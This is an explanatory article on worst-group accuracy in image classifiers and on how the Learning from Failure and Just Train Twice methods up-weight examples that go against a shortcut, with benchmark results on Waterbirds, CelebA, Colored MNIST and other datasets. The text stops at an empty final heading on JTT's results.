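# Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and worst-group accuracy on complex image datasets

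## What is worst-group accuracy, and why does ordinary training neglect some groups?

Worst-group accuracy is an image classifier's accuracy on the kind of picture it handles worst. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into classes. Researchers usually judge one by its average accuracy, the share of test pictures it gets right, but a high average can hide consistent failure on a small part of the data. *Learning from Failure* (LfF), by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), and *Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), are training methods that aim to fix such failures without anyone marking which training pictures belong to the neglected part.

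Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced a standard test case, the Waterbirds dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each image shows a bird cut out of its original photograph and pasted onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify the bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl, such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird (any other bird). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so the background predicts the label very well even though it isn't part of the bird.

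A feature of this kind is called a shortcut, a spurious feature or a bias attribute. Sagawa and colleagues added theirs deliberately, but shortcuts also occur by accident. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays largely by recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. The network did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

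A group consists of all examples that share a class and a shortcut value. Waterbirds has two bird types and two backgrounds, which make four groups of very unequal size: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Nam and colleagues call an example, whatever its class, bias-aligned if a rule that used only the shortcut would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would get it wrong. Waterbirds has 4,555 bias-aligned training images and 240 bias-conflicting ones.

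### Average and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It searches for the network parameters θ that make the average loss over all *n* training examples as small as possible, where the loss *ℓ_i* is a number that grows as the prediction for example *i* gets worse. Sorting the same sum by group shows how much each group counts:

$$\text{average loss}=\frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\dots+\ell_n(\theta)}{n}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

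Here *n_g* is the number of training examples in group *g* and *L_g* is their mean loss. The 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight, and the landbirds on land carry 73%.

The two accuracy measures differ in the same respect. With *A_g* for the test accuracy on group *g*, they are:

$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,A_g \qquad\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}A_g$$

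By convention, the average weights each group by its share of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues split the test birds of each type evenly between land and water backgrounds, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure, and then weighted the group results back to the training proportions. Liu and colleagues report an average of 97.3% for ERM on Waterbirds, but counting every test image equally gives about 86%, based on their accuracies for the four groups.

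Average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is very low. A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background would get all 4,555 bias-aligned images right and all 240 others wrong, for an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. If it also learned enough about birds to correctly classify half of the landbirds on water (92 images) and a quarter of the waterbirds on land (14 images), its average would rise to 97.2%, but its worst-group accuracy would be only 25%, because it would still misclassify three out of four waterbirds on land.

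Real classifiers behave much like this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Sagawa and colleagues made it a test case with 162,770 training images, in which the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the shortcut is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Only 1,387 of these images show blond men. The table combines group sizes from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) with the ERM accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured.

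| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training data | Test images | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 96.3% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 | 95.1% |
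| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 | 99.3% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 | 89.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 | 47.2% |

Weighting the four CelebA group accuracies by the groups' shares gives 95.6%, the average that Liu and colleagues report, even though the classifier is wrong about most blond men. If it had been wrong about all of them, the average would still have been 95.2%. The worst-group accuracy is also rather noisy, because it is measured on 180 test images, of which the classifier got about 85 right. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points for their own ERM result on this group.

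In CelebA, unlike Waterbirds, a group can go against the shortcut without being neglected. Non-blond women are conventionally called bias-conflicting because the shortcut links women with blond hair, yet they are the largest of the four groups, and ERM classifies 95.1% of them correctly. A rule that called every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right on only 55% of the training images. Blond men, the neglected group, also go against the shortcut, but they belong to the rarer class and are a small minority within it.

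Classifying hair colour matters little in itself, but it stands in for tasks where errors are more serious. Geirhos and colleagues mention face recognition with high error rates for minority groups, and hiring predictions from résumés that favour men. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) adds criminal justice and medicine to the fields where researchers have found networks relying on shortcuts. In the table, the CelebA classifier is wrong about fewer than one in a hundred non-blond men, one in nine blond women, and more than half of blond men. Neither a blond man nor whoever decides to use the system can infer his chance of being misclassified from the average accuracy of 95.6%.

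Worst-group accuracy measures performance on the group where a classifier does worst, not how equal its accuracy is across groups. By this measure, a classifier that scores 88% on one group and 99% on another beats one that scores 85% on both. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish their aim from fairness research that tries to make losses equal across groups. The measure also covers only the groups that someone has defined.

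### Why networks learn the shortcut

A rare group's small weight in the training loss only partly explains its neglect. Modern networks are large enough to fit every training image, and when they do, no group has any training loss left to weight. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, until it classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On test images, its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. (The table gives 72.6% for Waterbirds because ERM results on that dataset vary with the training settings.) Much of what the network learned from the 56 waterbirds on land did not carry over to new ones.

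Ordinary training seems to neglect some groups because networks first learn whatever is easiest. Nam and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits in which each digit nearly always had its own colour. When the task was to name the digit, accuracy on test images without that link was 50%, against 96% for a network whose training data also lacked it. When the task was to name the colour, the link did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. They concluded that a shortcut hurts only if it is easier to learn than the task itself. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, and found that networks can favour an easy feature over a more reliable one. Given images of a circle and a square whose colours both hinted at the class, a network relied too heavily on the larger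 shape even when it was the less reliable guide. This may be why networks so often rely on the background, which has many pixels, instead of the object in front of it. In the synthetic datasets of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks used only the simplest feature and ignored more complex ones that also predicted the label. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the tendency as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. The description has a fixed length, but the corrections grow with the number of examples, so a complex rule saves bits overall only once there is enough data. The paper's experiments used coloured digits, not photographs, but its account fits Waterbirds well, since the background rule leaves just 240 images to correct.

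Nam and colleagues also observed that the loss on bias-aligned examples drops quickly to almost nothing, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and falls only later. Early in training, the network's mistakes are therefore a clue to group membership, which LfF and JTT both use.

### Group DRO and the cost of group labels

If every training image carries a group label, an annotation that records which group it belongs to, there is a more direct remedy. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues proposed for large networks, replaces the weighted sum in ERM with a maximum over the same mean losses *L_g*:

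$$\text{worst-group loss}=\max_{g}L_g(\theta)$$

Group size no longer matters here. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest mean loss, they alone determine the value that training tries to reduce. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. This adds less than 5% to the running time. The classifier needs no group label at test time.

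Group DRO can fail in the same way as ERM, because when a network fits every training image, the highest group loss and the average loss both fall to zero. With standard settings, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst CelebA group. Sagawa and colleagues got group DRO to work by preventing a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. The network then gets some training examples wrong, and the training objective affects which ones. With the strong penalty, ERM did poorly on the rare group, reaching 37.8% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 86.7%. With further tuning, including an extra correction for small groups, group DRO's worst-group accuracy reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues treat these worst-group scores as an upper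 limit for methods that train without group labels.

Group labels can be hard to obtain. Someone must first identify the shortcut, and then people who understand it must label the training set by hand, which Nam and colleagues call "dauntingly laborious and expensive". Liu and colleagues give the example of online comments, where an annotator would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. LaBonte and colleagues also list privacy and fairness as possible obstacles. A company may have good reasons not to record the gender or ethnicity of everyone in its photographs.

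Rough group labels can help. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four. But even this requires someone who suspects the right shortcut and has a label for something close to it, for all 162,770 images. This is why researchers are interested in methods that infer the neglected examples from a first model's mistakes. These methods need less labelling, but Liu and colleagues still used group labels on a smaller validation set, a separate batch of images for choosing training settings.

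### What makes an image dataset complex

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes, four groups and one shortcut that networks pick up very early in training. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, argue that this is too simple a setting to judge methods by. A dataset is complex, in the sense that matters for LfF and JTT, if it departs from that pattern in one or more of these ways:

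- It has more than two classes. Joshi and colleagues built datasets with four.
- It has more groups. The number of groups is the number of classes times the number of shortcut values, so it grows quickly, and many groups may end up with few images.
- Several shortcuts are present at once. An image can then be bias-aligned for one and bias-conflicting for another.
- The images within a class vary a lot, so that some are hard for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that gaps between groups can widen even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, simply because a network finds one group more complex than another.
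- Some labels are wrong. Networks tend to fit wrongly labelled images late in training, as they do bias-conflicting ones.
- The shortcut is not the first thing a network learns. Joshi and colleagues contrast a feature with little variation, such as balls that are always white, with one that varies, such as balls of any colour, which takes longer to learn. The slower feature can still be a shortcut if the network learns it before the features that define the class.

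The distinction is not sharp. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains incorrect labels, and because its smallest group has only 56 images, even a few errors there would matter.

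## How do Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice find and up-weight neglected examples?

Learning from Failure (LfF) and Just Train Twice (JTT) each train two networks. The first learns the shortcut and does badly on images where the shortcut fails. The second, which is used as the final classifier, trains with more weight on those images. Neither method requires knowing what the shortcut is. They differ mainly in how they stop the first network from learning more than the shortcut, and in whether the image weights keep changing while the second network trains.

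### Why early losses point to a shortcut

The idea behind LfF comes from the coloured-digit experiment. Nam and colleagues found that the link between digit and colour harmed performance when the task was to name the digit, but not when it was to name the colour. Their dataset, Colored MNIST, has 60,000 training images, and in the version used for this experiment, 99% of the images of each digit share one colour. In the test images, every combination of digit and colour is equally common, so a network that used only colour would name one digit in ten correctly.

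The same happened on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Nearly all photographs of each kind of object have the same type of damage, such as added snow, fog or pixelation. Accuracy at naming the object fell from 80.0% to 22.7%, but accuracy at naming the damage fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

In the training data, colour predicts digit exactly as well as digit predicts colour, so the strength of the link can't explain why it does harm in only one direction. Nam and colleagues therefore attribute the harm to how easy each feature is to learn. They call a shortcut malignant if it lowers accuracy on test data where the link is absent, and benign if it doesn't.

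The argument is slightly circular, because Learning from Failure infers which feature is easier from the harm it does. The paper also varied the ease of the shortcut directly, with mixed results. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy under ordinary training fell from 35.4% with the mildest of four levels of corruption to 22.7% with the most severe. Severe corruption is easier to recognise, but it also hides the object, so the target becomes harder to learn too. On Colored MNIST, accuracy stayed close to 50% at all four levels of random variation within each colour, although less variation should make colour easier to learn. Colour may have been much easier to learn than shape at every level.

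The more useful finding for LfF is that, early in training, bias-conflicting images have a higher loss than bias-aligned images only when the shortcut is malignant. When the shortcut is benign, the two loss curves are almost indistinguishable. A high early loss can therefore flag images that go against a malignant shortcut in particular.

### LfF: two networks side by side

LfF trains two networks in parallel, a "biased model" and a "debiased model". At each step, it takes a small batch of training images and updates the biased model with a loss that reinforces whatever that model learned first. It then calculates a weight for each image from both networks' current losses and updates the debiased model with the weighted loss. Only the debiased model is used after training.

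The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy (CE), which equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The biased model uses generalised cross-entropy (GCE) instead:

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As *q* approaches zero, GCE turns into ordinary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an image that the network gets badly wrong can dominate an update. GCE can never exceed 1/*q*, which is about 1.4 at the value of 0.7 that Nam and colleagues use. The effect on training becomes clear from the gradient, which gives the size and direction of the parameter change that an image calls for:

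$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=-p^{\,q-1}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}=p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

The second step holds because the gradient of −ln *p* is −1/*p* times the gradient of *p*. So GCE multiplies each image's usual gradient by *p^q*. With *q* = 0.7, this factor is 0.99 at *p* = 0.99, 0.62 at *p* = 0.5, and 0.12 at *p* = 0.05.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe this as larger updates for images on which the network is confident. That is true only by comparison with ordinary cross-entropy. An image with *p* = 0.99 has little influence under either loss, because there is almost nothing left to correct. The gradient with respect to the network's score for the correct class has size 1 − *p* under cross-entropy and *p^q*(1 − *p*) under GCE. The GCE gradient is largest at *p* ≈ 0.41,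 so the images with the most influence are those that the network has begun to get right. For an image with *p* = 0.05, the gradient falls from 0.95 under cross-entropy to 0.12 under GCE.

On Colored MNIST, *p* starts at around 0.1 for every image because there are ten classes. Once the biased model begins to associate colours with digits, *p* rises for bias-aligned images and falls for bias-conflicting ones. GCE then widens the gap, because the bias-aligned images keep influencing the network's training and the bias-conflicting ones largely stop doing so.

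The debiased model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but LfF multiplies each image's loss by a weight:

$$W=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B+\mathrm{CE}_D}$$

CE_B is the image's cross-entropy under the biased model, and CE_D is its cross-entropy under the debiased model. The weight lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the biased model does much worse on the image than the debiased model. The table shows the weight for two invented images, where *p_B* and *p_D* are the probabilities that the biased and debiased models assign to the correct class.

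| Image | *p_B* | *p_D* | CE_B | CE_D | Weight *W* | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-conflicting | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Bias-aligned | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The bias-conflicting image gets about 17 times the weight of the bias-aligned one. If 1% of the training images looked like the first row and 99% like the second, the rare images would contribute about 5% of the debiased model's total loss without the weights and nearly half with them.

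The weights change throughout training. At the start, both networks are about equally wrong on every image, so all the weights are near 0.5. If the biased model's probability for the correct class stays at 0.05 on the bias-conflicting image while the debiased model's rises from 0.30 to 0.90, the weight rises from 0.71 to 0.97. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this weight multiplies a shrinking loss, which keeps the effect from running away. In the example, the weighted loss falls from 0.86 to 0.10.

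Nam and colleagues designed the formula for *W* to have no settings to tune. When they replaced it with a rule from RUBi, an earlier method that masks the main network's predictions with those of a biased one, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 74.0% to 52.4%.

GCE is essential to LfF. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy and changed nothing else, accuracy on Colored MNIST dropped from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it dropped from 41.4% to 25.2%, just above the 22.7% of ordinary training. They attribute the drops to the network learning part of the target as well as the shortcut when it is trained with the ordinary loss. On Colored MNIST such a network got 45% of bias-conflicting test images right, whereas a biased model trained with GCE did little better than guessing. Once the biased model recognises digits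 by their shape, a high loss no longer identifies the images with the wrong colour.

Even with GCE, the biased model does not always stay biased. In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tracked how LfF divides its weight between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. On Colored MNIST, the average bias-conflicting image's share of the weight rose at first and then fell, because the biased model's loss on those images eventually dropped faster than its loss on bias-aligned ones. Test accuracy on bias-conflicting images followed the same pattern. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the share kept rising. How long LfF's weights remain useful thus depends on the dataset, and someone without group labels cannot directly see when they stop being useful.

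Do and colleagues also found that the biased model could collapse without batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal values. In their runs, its cross-entropy suddenly jumped into the hundreds for all images and never recovered. A CE_B that large pushes *W* close to 1 for every image, which turns LfF back into ordinary training. They suspect this explains why published results for LfF vary so much. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images in Colored MNIST, two papers that used simple fully connected networks reported 52.5% and 63.9%, while two that used convolutional networks with batch normalisation reported 90.3% and 91.4%. The type of network probably accounts for some of this gap too, since ordinary training of a convolutional network reached 80% in Do and colleagues' tests.

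### JTT: one error set, fixed in advance

JTT replaces the two interacting networks with two separate rounds of ordinary training:

1. Train the identification model on the whole training set for *T* epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the data.
2. Collect every training image that this model misclassifies. These images form the error set *E*.
3. Build a larger training set that contains each image in *E* λ times and every other image once.
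4. Train the final model on this larger set.

The final model minimises the following sum, in which *ℓ_i* is again the loss on image *i*:

$$J(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i(\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i(\theta)$$

With λ = 1, JTT is the same as ordinary training. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that JTT should do at least as well as ordinary training if the validation set is large enough, since tuning can always select λ = 1. They choose *T* and λ by the final model's worst-group accuracy, so the validation images need group labels.

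In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best λ was 100 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. These values change the training data drastically. The paper's figures for the error sets imply that the Waterbirds set contained roughly 260 of the 4,795 training images and the CelebA set roughly 14,000 of 162,770. After repetition, these few images make up more than 80% of the final model's training examples in each epoch on either dataset. Each epoch also becomes five or six times as long, so Just Train Twice takes more compute than two ordinary training runs unless the final model trains for fewer epochs.

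The number of epochs *T* has to be limited because a modern network, given enough time, fits every training image, so the error set ends up empty. Even before then, the network memorises more and more bias-conflicting images, and these leave the error set although the network would still misclassify similar images that it hasn't seen. If training stops very early, the network still makes mistakes of every kind, so its error set gives little information about any shortcut. When Liu and colleagues varied *T* between 20 and 100 on Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high for *T* between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range.

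The best value of *T* differs greatly between datasets. Liu and colleagues used 60 epochs on Waterbirds but only one on CelebA. Most of this difference comes from dataset size, since 60 epochs on Waterbirds cover about 288,000 images and one epoch on CelebA covers about 163,000. They also restrained the identification model with a very low learning rate and a strong penalty on large parameters, so these settings also affect which images end up in the error set.

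Do and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own method, which also trains a biased classifier for a set number of epochs. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, the final results were worse when the biased classifier trained for a long time or for fewer than about ten epochs. With 5% bias-conflicting images, it reached about 90% accuracy on unbiased test images within ten epochs, so it had largely learned the digits, and they had to stop training it after one epoch. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% or fewer bias-conflicting images, it had still learned little about the objects after 160 epochs, and the stopping point hardly mattered. The right time to stop therefore depends on how hard the target is to learn and how common the bias-conflicting images are, and in practice nobody knows how common they are without group labels.

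### Soft weights and fixed sets

Liu and colleagues present JTT as a simpler version of LfF that omits the artificial bias of GCE. Nam and colleagues found that LfF fails without GCE. JTT can probably do without it because it stops its first model early, while LfF trains the biased model for as long as the debiased one. Early stopping and GCE are both meant to keep the first model from learning the target. Mucsányi and colleagues mention one or two epochs of ordinary training as a simpler substitute for LfF's biased model, and add that researchers tend to prefer gradual solutions over such thresholds.

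Liu and colleagues also argue, without testing it separately, that alternating updates of two networks, as in LfF, generally make training unstable. The collapse that Do and colleagues observed is a real instability in LfF, but they attribute it to GCE rather than to the alternating updates, because GCE leaves the network vulnerable to sudden large updates from rare images.

The two methods also weight images differently. JTT's weights depend only on whether the identification model was right or wrong, while LfF's depend on how wrong it was. Do and colleagues propose a third rule. They train the first model with GCE, as in LfF, but compute the weights only once, as in JTT. Each weight is 1/*p*, up to a maximum. The table applies the three rules to four images in a two-class task. It assumes that LfF's debiased model gives each image a probability of 0.6, that JTT uses λ = 100, and that Do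 and colleagues' maximum is above 20. All weights are relative to that of the last image.

| First model's probability for the correct class | LfF | JTT | Do and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (clearly wrong) | 44 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.45 (narrowly wrong) | 32 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 0.55 (narrowly right) | 28 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 (clearly right) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

JTT gives two nearly identical images very different weights if they fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. LfF avoids this jump, but it gives a high weight to any image the biased model classifies with low confidence, even if the classification is correct. This difference matters little when the first model is confident about nearly every image, and more when many images are hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

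Do and colleagues' rule has the advantage of a theoretical justification for its weights. They show that dividing each image's loss by the probability of its class given its shortcut value removes the link between class and shortcut from the training objective. If the biased classifier has learned only the shortcut, its output *p* approximates this probability. For data with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, they calculate that these images should count about 200 times as much as the others. In their Colored MNIST test, accuracy on bias-conflicting images was indeed highest with a maximum weight of 200.

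The same rule would give a weight of about 63 to a waterbird on land in Waterbirds, about 7 to a landbird on water, and just over 1 to images in the two common groups. JTT can't make this distinction because its λ is the same for every image in the error set. The two rare groups affect the balance of its training data only through how many of their images the identification model gets wrong.

### CVaR DRO and the refreshed error set

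A more obvious approach than either LfF or JTT would be to train a single network and keep concentrating on whichever images currently have the highest loss. A method called CVaR DRO does this. The name stands for distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk, a measure of average loss in the worst cases. Its objective assigns weights *w_i* to the *n* training examples in the least favourable way that the rules allow:

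$$J_{\mathrm{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha)=\max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

No example can have a weight above 1/(α*n*), so the worst-case weighting spreads the weight evenly over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. The objective is therefore the average loss of those examples. With α = 0.2 on Waterbirds, the 959 images with the highest loss would share the weight equally, and the other 3,836 would have zero weight.

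If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, no group can have a higher average loss than the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. CVaR DRO reduces the loss on that fraction, which lowers an upper limit on the worst-group loss without using group labels. But it guards against every possible subset of that size, not just real groups. The images with the highest loss may include blurred photographs, odd poses and wrong labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that the objective is too conservative for this reason.

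Just Train Twice reports a second weakness in CVaR DRO. During training on Waterbirds, the contents of its high-loss fraction swung back and forth between groups. At some points the fraction contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, whereas JTT's error set contained nearly 90% of them throughout. On CelebA, with α equal to the share of blond men, the high-loss fraction contained only 13% of the blond men, against almost 95% for the error set. But the error set was about ten times as large, which explains part of the difference on CelebA.

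The swings occur because the loss on a neglected group's images falls as soon as the network improves on that group. Those images then drop out of the high-loss fraction, and the network can neglect them again.

To test whether this constant re-selection does harm, Liu and colleagues added it to JTT. They trained an identification model for 50 epochs on Waterbirds and used its error set to start training the final model. Every *K* epochs, they replaced the error set with the images the final model was getting wrong. They retuned the other settings for each value of *K*.

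| Error set | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (standard JTT) | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Updated every 50 epochs | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Updated every 30 epochs | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| Updated every 20 epochs | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Updated every 10 epochs | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a fixed error set appears to be critical for JTT, at least on Waterbirds, but their results support only the narrower claim that frequent updates hurt. Updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while updating it every 30 or 50 epochs did not lower it. The best result in the table comes from a run with updates, but its two-point lead over standard JTT is too small to mean much with 642 test images in the worst group. Liu and colleagues also keep the version of each model that does best on validation data, so a run with rare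 updates may score well largely because of the original error set.

The experiment isn't evidence against LfF, even though LfF recalculates its weights at every step. In CVaR DRO and the refreshed version of JTT, the network being trained selects its own examples, so an image loses weight as the network improves on it. In LfF, the selection depends on a separate biased model that never learns from the debiased one, and *W* rises when the debiased model improves on an image. The risk for LfF is that the biased model may start to learn the target, as it did on Colored MNIST.

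### Shared assumptions

LfF and JTT both depend on the first model learning the shortcut before the target. Mucsányi and colleagues note that LfF fails on Colored MNIST if colour is the target and the digit is the shortcut. The biased model then learns colour, and *W* steers the debiased model away from it. The data don't show which of the two features is the shortcut, because that depends on what people want the classifier to do. Nam and colleagues accept that someone has to judge whether the shortcut in a dataset is easy to learn. They consider this human knowledge easy to provide, because it takes only a yes or a no.

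The assumption has theoretical support under certain conditions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a shortcut dominates early learning if it is frequent in the training data and produces a stronger signal than the real feature. The proof applies to a simplified model of very wide networks, in which training behaves almost like fitting a linear function. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why networks rely on shortcuts so consistently when training is stopped early, and the theorem explains this, at least in the simplest case.

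*Complexity Matters* (2024) varied how complex the shortcut was and how closely it followed the label, and found that a network does not always learn the shortcut and the real feature in separate phases. If the phases overlap, no value of *T* gives an identification model that has learned only the shortcut. The paper names this as a limitation of methods that exploit early learning of the shortcut. It also found that networks learn the real feature more slowly when the shortcut is simpler or follows the label more closely. LfF and JTT should therefore separate the two most easily when the shortcut is both very simple and very reliable, as in Colored MNIST.

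Both methods also assume that the first model's mistakes mark the neglected group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes JTT's misclassified examples as "proxies for hard or bias-conflicting examples", but hard examples are not always bias-conflicting. An image can be hard because the object is small, its class is rare or its label is wrong, and neither algorithm can distinguish these cases from a conflict with the shortcut.

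Wrong labels are a particular problem for LfF. Nam and colleagues took GCE and the value *q* = 0.7 from earlier work on training networks with wrong labels, where the purpose was to make a network ignore examples that don't fit the general pattern. In LfF, GCE makes the biased model ignore both bias-conflicting and mislabelled images, and the debiased model then concentrates on both. JTT has the same problem. If the identification model correctly recognises a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, the image counts as an error, and the final model trains on the wrong label 100 times per epoch.

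Finally, the training data must contain enough bias-conflicting examples. Nam and colleagues state that some must exist, and argue that they do in real applications. Up-weighting can't help a group with no training images, and for a very small group it only trains the network on the same few images more often. On Colored MNIST, LfF's accuracy fell from 85.4% with 3,000 bias-conflicting images to 63.4% with 300, which is about three images for each of the 90 possible pairings of a digit with a colour other than its usual one.

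## How well did they do on small benchmarks, and what did that depend on?

In their original papers, LfF and JTT both beat ordinary training by wide margins. In later tests, much of the gain depended on how researchers chose the training settings, how unequal the classes were, and how strong the shortcut was.

### LfF on digits, objects, faces and actions

Nam and colleagues tested LfF on four image datasets and reported unbiased accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. An unbiased test set contains every combination of class and shortcut value equally often, so the score is an average over groups. Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 each have 100 such combinations, 90 of them bias-conflicting. A classifier that relies on the shortcut therefore scores badly, but one that fails on only a few combinations can still score well.

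| Dataset | Bias-conflicting training images | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
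| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so the number of classes alone doesn't decide whether LfF works. But the datasets are simple in that each class has exactly one usual colour or type of damage, and the link is equally strong for every class.

With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, LfF also recovered less than half of the accuracy that ordinary training loses when the data contain the link: 46% for the digits and 22% for the objects.

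LfF beat group DRO in every row, which is surprising because group DRO had a group label for each training image. Discussing a similar result on faces, Nam and colleagues point out that group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, not the average over groups. Small group sizes probably also helped LfF, since a bias-conflicting group in the hardest version of Colored MNIST has only about three images, which is very few for estimating a group's loss. The training settings in the LfF paper probably helped too, because they include neither a strong penalty on large parameters nor early stopping, and Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs one or the other.

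On CelebA, LfF helped more with predicting blond hair than heavy make-up, with gender as the shortcut for both. For blond hair, unbiased accuracy rose from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to group DRO's 85.4%. For heavy make-up, it rose only from 62.0% to 66.2%. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups for make-up rose from 33.8% to 45.5%, compared with 50.2% for group DRO.

Nam and colleagues built the fourth dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), because they lacked a realistic test. It has photographs of six actions, each with a typical setting: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field, and pole vaulting against the sky. The training set is the 1,941 photographs that crowd workers judged to show an action in its typical setting, and the test set is the other 654. LfF reached 63.0% accuracy, compared with 51.9%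 for ordinary training, and did better on all six actions. But the results are noisy. Ordinary training's accuracy on climbing had a standard deviation of 17.5 points over three runs, and only 42 test images show fishing.

LfF's gain on BAR is also hard to explain with the theory behind the method. LfF is supposed to need some bias-conflicting images, and BAR's training set was designed to have none. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to extra training on relatively hard images. If they are right, LfF can help even without examples that go against the shortcut. Alternatively, the crowd workers may have let a few such images into the training set.

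### JTT on birds, faces and text

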